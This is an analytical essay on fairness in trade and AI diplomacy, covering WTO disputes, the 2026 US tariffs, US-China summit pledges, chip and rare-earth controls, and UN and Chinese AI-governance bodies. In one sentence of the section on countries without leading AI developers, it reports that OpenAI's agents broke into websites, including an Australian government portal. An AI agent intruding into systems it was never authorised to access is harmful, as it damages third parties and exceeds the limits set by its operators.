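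A fair argument was not enough to change American policy on cotton. The declaration on medicines interpreted an existing agreement, and its cost fell on companies that could still charge high prices in rich countries. Ending cotton subsidies would have required Congress to take money from farmers who had powerful allies in Congress. The anthrax scare had also put the United States in a position similar to that of countries seeking medicines, but it never faced a comparable threat to its cotton growers' livelihoods. The timing also fits Steinberg's account, since the medicines coalition needed a declaration at the start of a trade round, while the West African cotton growers needed binding cuts at the end.

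Brazil did better with the same complaint because it could retaliate. It won a WTO case against the cotton subsidies in 2005. In 2009 arbitrators authorised it to raise tariffs on American goods and, once its retaliation exceeded a certain amount, to suspend American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and ended the dispute in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million. The United States kept subsidising American growers, and the four African countries received none of the settlement money.

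The Doha Round broke down in 2008, largely because the United States and India could not agree on how far poor countries could protect their farmers from surges of imports. In 2015 ministers could not agree to reaffirm its aims. Thomas lists several ordinary reasons for the deadlock, including the growing number of members and the political sensitivity of farming and services. Thomas also thinks rich countries made matters worse by subsidising their own farmers for decades while preaching free trade, which led others to doubt that they believed in the principle.

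### When judges decide

Under the GATT, a government that lost a case could block the ruling, because adopting it required a consensus that included the loser. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes against it. The WTO also set deadlines, created a standing Appellate Body of seven judges, and allowed winners to retaliate if losers did not comply.

In *Judicialization Matters!* (2008), the political scientist Bernhard Zangl tested whether the change affected American behaviour by comparing four pairs of disputes between the United States and the European Community. Each pair consisted of one case under the GATT and one under the WTO. The United States followed the required procedure more closely under the WTO. The two sides were fairly equal in power in both periods, so a shift in power does not easily explain the difference. However, eight disputes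 is a small sample, and a government can follow the procedure and still delay the remedy.

Two disputes over American tax breaks for exporters show how GATT and the WTO differed. A GATT panel ruled against the first tax break in 1976. The United States refused to accept the decision unless three European countries accepted similar rulings against their own tax laws, and members did not adopt the reports until 1981. Congress replaced the tax break with another in 1984. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against that one in 2000 and against a revised version in 2002. Arbitrators then allowed Europe to impose duties on about $4 billion of American goods a year. Europe began imposing the duties in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October.

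The judges established that the United States had broken the rules, and the European duties gave Congress a reason to act. Antigua could not make a comparable threat. It won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, and two years later arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The United States did not lift the restrictions, and more than a decade later Antigua was still asking for a settlement. Judges can make fairness rules precise and stop a government from judging its own case, but a poor country may still be unable to enforce a decision in its favour.

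In 1999 a WTO panel accepted an American trade law because of a public assurance from the US government. The law, Section 301, lets the president punish foreign trade practices. Europe had complained that it allowed the United States to declare a breach of WTO rules without waiting for the WTO to decide. American officials assured the panel that their government would wait. The panel warned that its finding would no longer hold if the United States broke that promise.

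In 2018 the first Trump administration used Section 301 to impose tariffs on China without first obtaining a WTO ruling, saying that WTO rules did not cover most of the practices it objected to. When China complained, the United States defended the tariffs as necessary to protect "public morals", including American standards against theft and unfair competition. In September 2020 a WTO panel accepted that those standards could count as public morals but found that the United States had not shown how the tariffs protected them. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear the case.

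The American government had been blocking new appointments to the Appellate Body for several years, and since December 2019 the body has lacked the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. American officials under presidents of both parties complained that the judges missed deadlines and invented obligations that members had never accepted. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism. Almost all wanted to fill the vacancies, but appointments require consensus, so one member could block them. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the empty Appellate Body and keep the ruling from becoming binding. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case to the European Union over nickel exports. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, which the United States has not joined.

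### Tariffs in the name of reciprocity

In April 2025 President Trump announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on all imports, with higher rates for about 60 trading partners. News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) describes the resulting tariffs as the highest in nearly a century. Trump justified the increases by calling them "reciprocal", a word American governments had used for decades to describe lowering tariffs together. Developing countries had rejected such reciprocity as unfair to the poor.

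The grievance behind the tariffs is real. GATT reciprocity matched concessions, so countries could still have very different tariffs. In his order, the president noted that the average American tariff was 3.3 percent and the average Indian one 17 percent. Europe charged 10 percent on imported cars and the United States 2.5 percent, though the United States also charged 25 percent on pickup trucks. Democratic administrations had likewise complained that China subsidised its factories to produce far more than its own people could buy. According to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026), the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that years of declarations at the WTO and at summits had failed to change this, an argument similar to the one made by people who doubt the value of declarations.

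But the higher rates did not match what other countries charged. The administration divided the American goods deficit with each country by the value of American goods imports from it, then halved the result. In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and had a deficit of $295 billion, or 67 percent of imports, so the tariff was set at 34 percent. Countries with which the United States had no deficit still faced a 10 percent tariff. Australia charged almost no tariffs on American goods and bought about $35 billion of them, while selling the United States only $17 billion. The same formula would have let Australia charge a 26 percent tariff on American goods. The American government would hardly have accepted that, so the formula fails the role-reversal standard.

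The tariffs won concessions from more than 20 trading partners, which agreed to open their markets or make other deals. The European Union accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Neither the GATT's idea of reciprocity nor a simple matching of tariffs would support that exchange.

The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026 on grounds unrelated to fairness. Trump had declared the trade deficit a national emergency, as Wiseman (2026) explains in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*, and the court held that the emergency law did not allow a president to impose tariffs. The government estimated that it owed importers $166 billion in refunds. By late October it had validated claims worth nearly $138 billion, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges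 Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026), and was still contesting in court how broadly it had to pay refunds. US judges applying a US statute had imposed a cost on the government that trading partners' appeals to fairness had not.

Trump immediately used another law to impose a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world. A trade court ruled in May that this tariff was also unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, according to The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026). The tariff expired in July after 150 days, its legal limit. The administration then relied on laws that mention unfairness directly. It used Section 301 to impose tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 countries that it accused of tolerating forced labour, and importers have challenged those tariffs in court. It also announced 50 percent tariffs on some Canadian goods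 under a 1930 law against discrimination. These apply even to goods that would otherwise enter duty-free under the North American trade agreement, according to Mondaq's *Canada Trade* (2026).

On 25 November 2026 Greer proposed the largest replacement. His office, the USTR (2026), found that 14 economies had "unreasonable" policies that encouraged too much manufacturing and burdened American commerce. It objected to practices including industrial planning and cheap loans to favoured industries, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The United States has itself spent tens of billions of dollars attracting chip factories. It could answer that China's support is far larger and lasts longer, but a fair rule would then need to set a limit on support that also applied to American subsidies.

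Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) compares the main proposed rates with the ones the court struck down. Some of the proposed rates could rise or fall as trade talks progress.

| Economy | Struck down | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 20% |
| European Union | 15% | 15% |
| Japan | 15% | 15% |
| India | 25% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 20% | 15% |
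| Vietnam | 20% | 35% |

The proposed rates are so close to the old ones that the administration appears to have chosen the tariffs before it found any unfairness. The proposals also cover nearly all goods from each economy, although the investigations examined only certain manufacturing industries. However, the administration has exempted some products and, unlike in 2025, has to follow a public procedure. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had written in a dissent that the court's decision might not restrain presidents much, because other laws could justify most of the same tariffs.

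Critics object to the tariffs' expected effects as well as the reasoning behind them. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning research group, said in a statement quoted by News India Times that the tariffs would raise costs for families without bringing back jobs. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, accepts that excess capacity is a global problem but expects the tariffs to make it harder for the United States to solve.

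The new tariffs are not yet in force. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January. Any of the 14 economies could also bring a complaint to the WTO, but if the United States lost, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

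## Did the 2026 fairness pledges change how the United States and China dealt with each other over AI?

In 2026, the American government promised China a fair relationship while preparing new tariffs on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and "fairness" appeared in an official account of each meeting. Over the same months, the United States restricted sales of the advanced chips that Chinese companies needed to train AI models, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers needed for magnets, electronics and weapons.

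### One phrase at three summits

The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) recounts that in May the United States endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a concept Xi had promoted, on the basis of fairness and reciprocity. Each government wrote its own account of the summit. Fortune (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced mutual tariff cuts, which the White House left out of its account.

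The two governments added "respect" to the phrase later, and the idea probably came from Beijing. On 30 June China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, that both sides should uphold "equality, respect and mutual benefit", according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM says China, U.S. should stay on course* (2026). By September both governments were using "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The phrase came first in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it from the American fact sheet. American officials still left "respect" out of the fact sheet's title, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

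In November the wording came only from China. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the three words to Xi and does not include them in its summary of Trump's remarks. The White House had not yet issued its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but neither government published the plan's contents or a timetable.

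| Summit | Source of the wording | Wording | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | White House | "fairness and reciprocity" | Absent from the American text; China announced a dialogue days later |
| Washington, September | Both governments, in separate lists | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | China | "respect, fairness and reciprocity" | Xi's call for coordination on safety and human control |

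Neither government defined "respect", "fairness" or "reciprocity" in these texts. Wang defined them afterwards, in a September briefing recorded in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said respect covered sovereignty, each country's choice of social system, and its "core interests and major concerns". Chinese officials often talk about Taiwan in those terms, so the United States could accept the word "respect" and still reject Beijing's meaning. Wang said fairness meant settling differences through consultation and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Reciprocity, he said, meant that neither country stood above the other or bullied it, and that cooperation was balanced.

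Wang defines fairness by results, while fairness in reasoning concerns the arguments behind a demand. Under his definition, whichever country is ahead would face the greatest demands, which means the United States in AI and China in rare earths. American officials have always been open about wanting to stay far ahead in AI. They probably agreed to the word "fairness" because it didn't commit them to Wang's definition.

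### What they agreed about AI

The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Xi and President Joe Biden had authorised in 2023. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two presidents nevertheless agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

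The talks lapsed under Trump. Then in April 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before the May summit. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described its purpose as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists, an aim both governments could support without giving up anything.

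The United States and China were still suspicious of each other. When the heads of leading American AI companies called for tighter regulation in September, Trump described fears of extinction as a conspiracy to help China catch up. Chinese state media called the warnings fearmongering meant to keep China behind, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Officials held the first session of the dialogue in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that American negotiators proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry confirming the session. Days later the presidents endorsed the dialogue and a "communication channel" for incidents, and promised another exchange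 in November.

The two governments did not settle on a name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", or SI. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using "AI".

The gaps in the plan for the incident channel are more serious. In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. China's public summary did not include this item. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists what the governments had not disclosed by 17 November:

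- which incidents either side would have to report
- who would staff the channel
- what a government should do after receiving an alert
- the date of the November exchange.

These details determine whether anyone could tell that a promise had been broken. Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. If the two governments have not defined a reportable incident, the United States could stay silent and later say the break-in had not seemed serious enough. China might meanwhile mistake the accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American government broadcaster VOA that both countries would have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

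By early December, the military channels had been more active than the AI dialogue. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but Xinhua's account of their meeting mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue.

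### An understanding with no text

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Xinhua reported a more general remark from Xi, that AI should always remain under human control, and did not mention military uses.

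Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said in the same interview that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. If a general ordered a battle and a drone then chose its own target, that would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

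Even the broader version leaves open how much the human has to do, so an officer who approves 200 computer-generated targets in an hour would count as involved in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether a person or a computer had made the decision.

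The understanding may still be sincere, since neither president is likely to want a computer to start a war, and both countries had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. These reasons also make the understanding weak evidence that the fairness pledge changed anything.

### Copying, chips and the American lead

In April 2026, shortly before the first fairness pledge, the White House's science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI models. The technique, called distillation, involves sending a strong model a huge number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. The memorandum called for government agencies and AI companies to share intelligence about such campaigns and defend against them together.

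This complaint could pass the role-reversal test, since a Chinese company would presumably object if American competitors secretly copied its best model. A fair rule would apply to copying by companies in either country. But the dispute does not appear on China's list of results from the September summit, even though it concerns dealings between the two countries' AI companies far more directly than most of the listed items.

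The American government relaxed some chip restrictions around the time of the May summit. It approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. The H200 is a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia. American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. China worried that Americans could tamper with the chips while they were there. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and in November Bessent said China had ordered few.

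As the September summit ended, Trump rejected sharing American AI technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said the United States would not slow down. Others have estimated a smaller lead. Fudan University cites a March 2026 ranking in which the best American model scored only 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one, although the United States had about 23 times as much private investment in AI.

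On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use chips they couldn't import. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bessent's Treasury Department helped direct and write the rule while he led the AI dialogue with China.

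China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule (Global Times, 2026). Xi still met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China may respond later, but the rule did not stop the summit or make it noticeably less friendly. If the rule broke the fairness pledge, the United States had suffered little for it by early December.

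### Would either country accept the other's controls?

China announced broad new controls on rare earths in October 2025, after the United States raised its tariffs. China said the controls protected its national security, and American officials called them coercion. Chinese officials make the same complaint about American chip controls, which the United States defends as a security measure.

The best American argument is that advanced AI could give a rival a military or cyber advantage that would be hard to reverse. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports that Bessent called American laboratories "our shield" against hostile AI and said they needed the best chips to keep their lead. Rubio argued that selling the most advanced chips would be "dumb" because China could copy them and move ahead. On this view, chip controls withhold a specific, dangerous capability,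 while a shortage of rare earths can also stop a car factory. China tightened its rare earth controls during a tariff fight and relaxed them in exchange for concessions, which suggests it was using them to bargain.

China can answer that rare earths go into missiles and fighter jets, so it has as strong a security reason to restrict them as the United States has to restrict chips. China's October 2025 rules also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, but the United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Besides citing the danger of particular uses, American officials openly say they want to keep China behind, a reason they would not accept from China. The revenue charge on H200 sales weakens the American case further, because paying the US government a share does not make a chip safer.

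The two governments' demands are hard to reconcile with their own policies. In May, according to the White House, China agreed to address American concerns about its restrictions on selling rare-earth processing equipment and technology. The United States was asking for the know-how behind a Chinese lead. Trump said in September that those in the lead don't "open it up", and China could refuse the American request for the same reason. China, meanwhile, complains about unfair access to chips while rationing metals that American factories need.

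Both governments might accept a rule that lets them withhold goods that would directly strengthen a rival's armed forces but bars them from using shortages to raise money or win unrelated concessions. Some chip controls and some rare-earth controls would be allowed under this rule. But the same chip can be used to run a hospital's software or plan a cyberattack, and the same magnet can go into a washing machine or a missile. Each government would want to decide for itself which exports were dangerous, and they could not settle that disagreement by appealing to fairness alone.

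### Did the pledge cause any restraint?

The governments meet the first condition of the four-part test, since by September both had made the pledge in the same words. The other conditions require a case in which one government gave up something it wanted because of the pledge.

The AI dialogue is weak evidence that the fairness pledge changed how the two governments dealt with each other. Both wanted warning of a dangerous accident, so they already had a reason to talk. The timing also counts against the pledge, because discussions of an emergency channel had begun before the May summit. China did become more willing to discuss AI risks than it had been in 2024, when it turned the talks to export controls, but the alarm over Mythos is enough to explain that change.

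A better candidate is an American rule that would have extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. The United States wanted the rule but had agreed to delay it until November 2026 under a trade deal reached a year earlier, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) reports that, in return, China suspended its October 2025 rare-earth controls and promised general export licences for American users. Both governments made these concessions six months before the first fairness pledge, and each side's concessions gave the other a reason to keep its own. Such strategic reciprocity can work without any commitment to fairness.

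China had not fully delivered its side of the deal. In September, American officials said rare-earth shipments were still too low. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but had fallen behind on a separate pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. If the May pledges had strengthened China's sense of obligation, one would expect at least the shipments to have recovered. But low shipments could have ordinary causes, such as slow licensing, so they do not prove bad faith.

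Trade interests explain much of the remaining restraint. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls while its economy was struggling. American officials wanted rare earths, and American chip companies wanted Chinese customers. The September summit extended the truce by only two months, so both sides kept the option of a new trade fight.

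Domestic politics gave the United States reasons both to sell more to China and to restrict chip sales. Trump's Republican Party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, particularly in farming states, so he had reason to seek more Chinese farm purchases. At their Shenzhen meeting he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". But Nvidia's chief executive had recently resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and critics were accusing the Commerce Department of failing to stop chips from reaching China. This created pressure for a tougher chip rule, and the government issued one.

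Another possible reason for holding back is courtesy before a summit. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, so a new restriction at almost any time risked spoiling the next one. The November chip rule shows that this mattered little once the United States had a strong reason to act. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, sees a similar pattern across Trump's second term, in which friendly gestures toward Xi have accompanied competitive measures by the rest of the administration.

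The best evidence for some influence is that Chinese officials have begun to use the pledge as an argument. In September Wang called on the United States to treat Chinese companies fairly. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a foreign ministry spokesman described the AI dialogue as resting on respect, fairness and reciprocity. This could be an early stage of rhetorical entrapment. But unlike the European Union, which had written admission rules, the United States has promised China only an undefined "fairness", so it can say that protecting its lead is fair.

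The pledge may also have made meetings easier to arrange. Officials who need approval to speak to a rival can point out that their president has endorsed a stable relationship. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research group in Beijing, told CBS News that the working-level talks suggested an effort to make that stability last. The benefit to scheduling meetings is modest and hard to separate from the effect of Trump's warm relations with Xi.

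No case from 2026 therefore passes the test. The governments held back where they had already traded concessions or shared a fear, and the United States tightened its chip rules when it wanted to. But the pledge is too new and too vague for these cases to prove that it will never matter. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, when each government will again have to decide whether to hold back its export controls.

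## What has fairness meant for countries without leading AI developers?

Most governments have no company that can build a leading AI model, and they are not included when the United States and China discuss the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent or so.

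### What these governments ask for

The oldest complaint from countries without leading AI developers is about how AI rules are made. They want seats where governments write those rules, and enough money and staff to take part. A UN statement in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) says the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules.

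Countries without leading AI developers also want a share of computing power, models and training, and how much they would get depends heavily on the standard of fair division. Dividing the supercomputers' capacity equally among the world's people would give the United States about 4 percent and China about 17 percent. Dividing it in proportion to investment would change the current distribution much less. The actual requests are for investment, skills and affordable access, since nobody proposes moving the machines. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the chairs of the UN talks in Geneva in July 2026 noted broad agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone". A hospital that rents a foreign chatbot has access, but the supplier can cut it off. Capacity means having engineers who can adapt the model and regulators who can test it, which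 a country would keep even if the supplier withdrew.

Protection from risks created elsewhere involves both procedure and distribution. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Australia could ask for a warning system and a voice in how American companies test such agents, or for compensation. The American government would surely want both if an Australian company's agents had broken into one of its portals.

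These governments don't all want the same things. In consultations before the Geneva talks, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Uruguay, which had spoken for the bloc in February, called in its own statement for AI grounded in human rights law.

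### Declarations in Paris and New Delhi

At France's AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI. *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. The United States objected to regulation in general, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry.

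A year later the United States did sign the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi, and so did China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations supported the text at first. The total later reached 91. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, the text says that humanity should share AI's benefits equitably and that governments should respect national sovereignty. The declaration contains no concrete commitments. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that a charter on spreading affordable access to basic AI resources is voluntary. The promises that leading AI companies made at the summit are also voluntary.

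Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls it noteworthy that the United States signed the declaration after refusing to sign in Paris. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, repeated at the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Since the United States could sign the declaration and reject global governance in the same week, signing did not require it to give anything up, so the signature fails the second condition of the four-part test.

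### A treaty with a small membership

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, went further and wrote a treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden, were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must make sure that public bodies respect human rights when they use AI, and must offer remedies to people whose rights are violated. Signing alone does not create those duties, and the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. It exempts national security, and each country chooses whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies directly or to deal with them by other means.

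Eleven non-members helped to draft the convention, among them Japan, Mexico and Peru. None was African, and neither China nor Russia took part. Countries that did not help draft it can join only by invitation and have to accept the text as it stands. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* counts the convention among several frameworks that apply only to small groups of states. The convention gives individuals rights against the misuse of AI but does not entitle poorer countries to computing power.

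### Seats at the United Nations

Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, which in August 2025 created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality. The United States and China, which together have about 90 percent of the computing power, can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. Each body has one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

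The resolution gives these seats little power. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and neither body may deal with military AI. The UN staff who support them must work within existing budgets, and travel support for delegates from developing countries depends on donations. The Group of 77 and China said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up on capacity-building or meaningful participation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

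The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. The United States could have forced a vote. At the same meeting it forced one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. Within a month it was opposing the UN's plans for AI in a Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026 it demanded a vote on appointing the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Most of its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert Russia had nominated.

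The American delegate cited sovereignty and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The same objection applied in August, when the United States let the resolution pass. Under Elster's consistency constraint, such a reversal should cost a country some credibility, but the United States suffered no obvious consequence beyond losing the vote.

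Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the absence of the United States, though Tanner and colleagues record that a White House adviser spoke there. The United States, which has most of the computing power, sent no senior figure, while more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

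The panel presented a report warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI's dangers is clear. The panel's chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary by its own chairs. As Aneja and Gupta point out, the UN has no authority to turn such talks into enforceable commitments. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that when someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get more than "a performative seat at the table", she replied that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible".

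| Forum | Who joined | Who refused or stayed out | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European Union, Britain, United States and others signed | China and Russia had no part in it | Yes, for countries that ratify, once in force |
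| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 117 countries voted for its members | United States and Paraguay voted against | None on AI policy |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | 163 delegations | United States sent only a junior delegation | None |

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has presented itself as the main supporter of equal access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and that autumn Xi Jinping told Pacific leaders the organization would help make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The legal site Just Security interprets China's 2025 action plan on AI governance as part of the same strategy, which it says developed in opposition to American export controls.

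On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Stan (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No Western government signed. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators celebrated "AI partnerships with 28 nations", presumably the other signatories. China's economic planning agency also published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

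Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no amount of money or computing power that China must provide, and no deadline. Experts at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They also said few African countries had joined, which is hard to reconcile with Stan's count of ten.

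Chinese companies have helped other countries by releasing models that anyone can download and run. A government that downloads one can keep using it whatever happens to its relations with Beijing, which brings it closer to having its own AI capacity than a subscription would. But free models also win users for companies competing with better-known American rivals, and the experts noticed Chinese developers moving toward staged and partial releases under commercial pressure. If these companies become less open when openness gets expensive, they probably weren't releasing models out of a commitment to equal access.

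China's share of computing power gives another reason for doubt. China has about 15 percent of the capacity in the largest supercomputers and about 17 percent of the world's people. Dividing capacity equally by population would therefore take a great deal from the United States and nothing from China. Chinese officials might sincerely accept that principle if the positions were reversed, but so far supporting it has not required China to give up any computing power.

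China could show its commitment by giving something up, such as reserving some of its scarce advanced chips for the organisation's poorer members or accepting a safety rule that its own companies opposed. There is no sign yet of either. Some Chinese commentators instead describe China as one of the countries that others have shut out. Asia Times quotes a columnist, Chen Xia, who says the United States wants rules that would keep other nations permanently behind, whereas China only seeks a fairer voice. China has a real grievance about chips, but it also has the second-largest supply of them, while most of its partners lack them.

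### The American case against global rules

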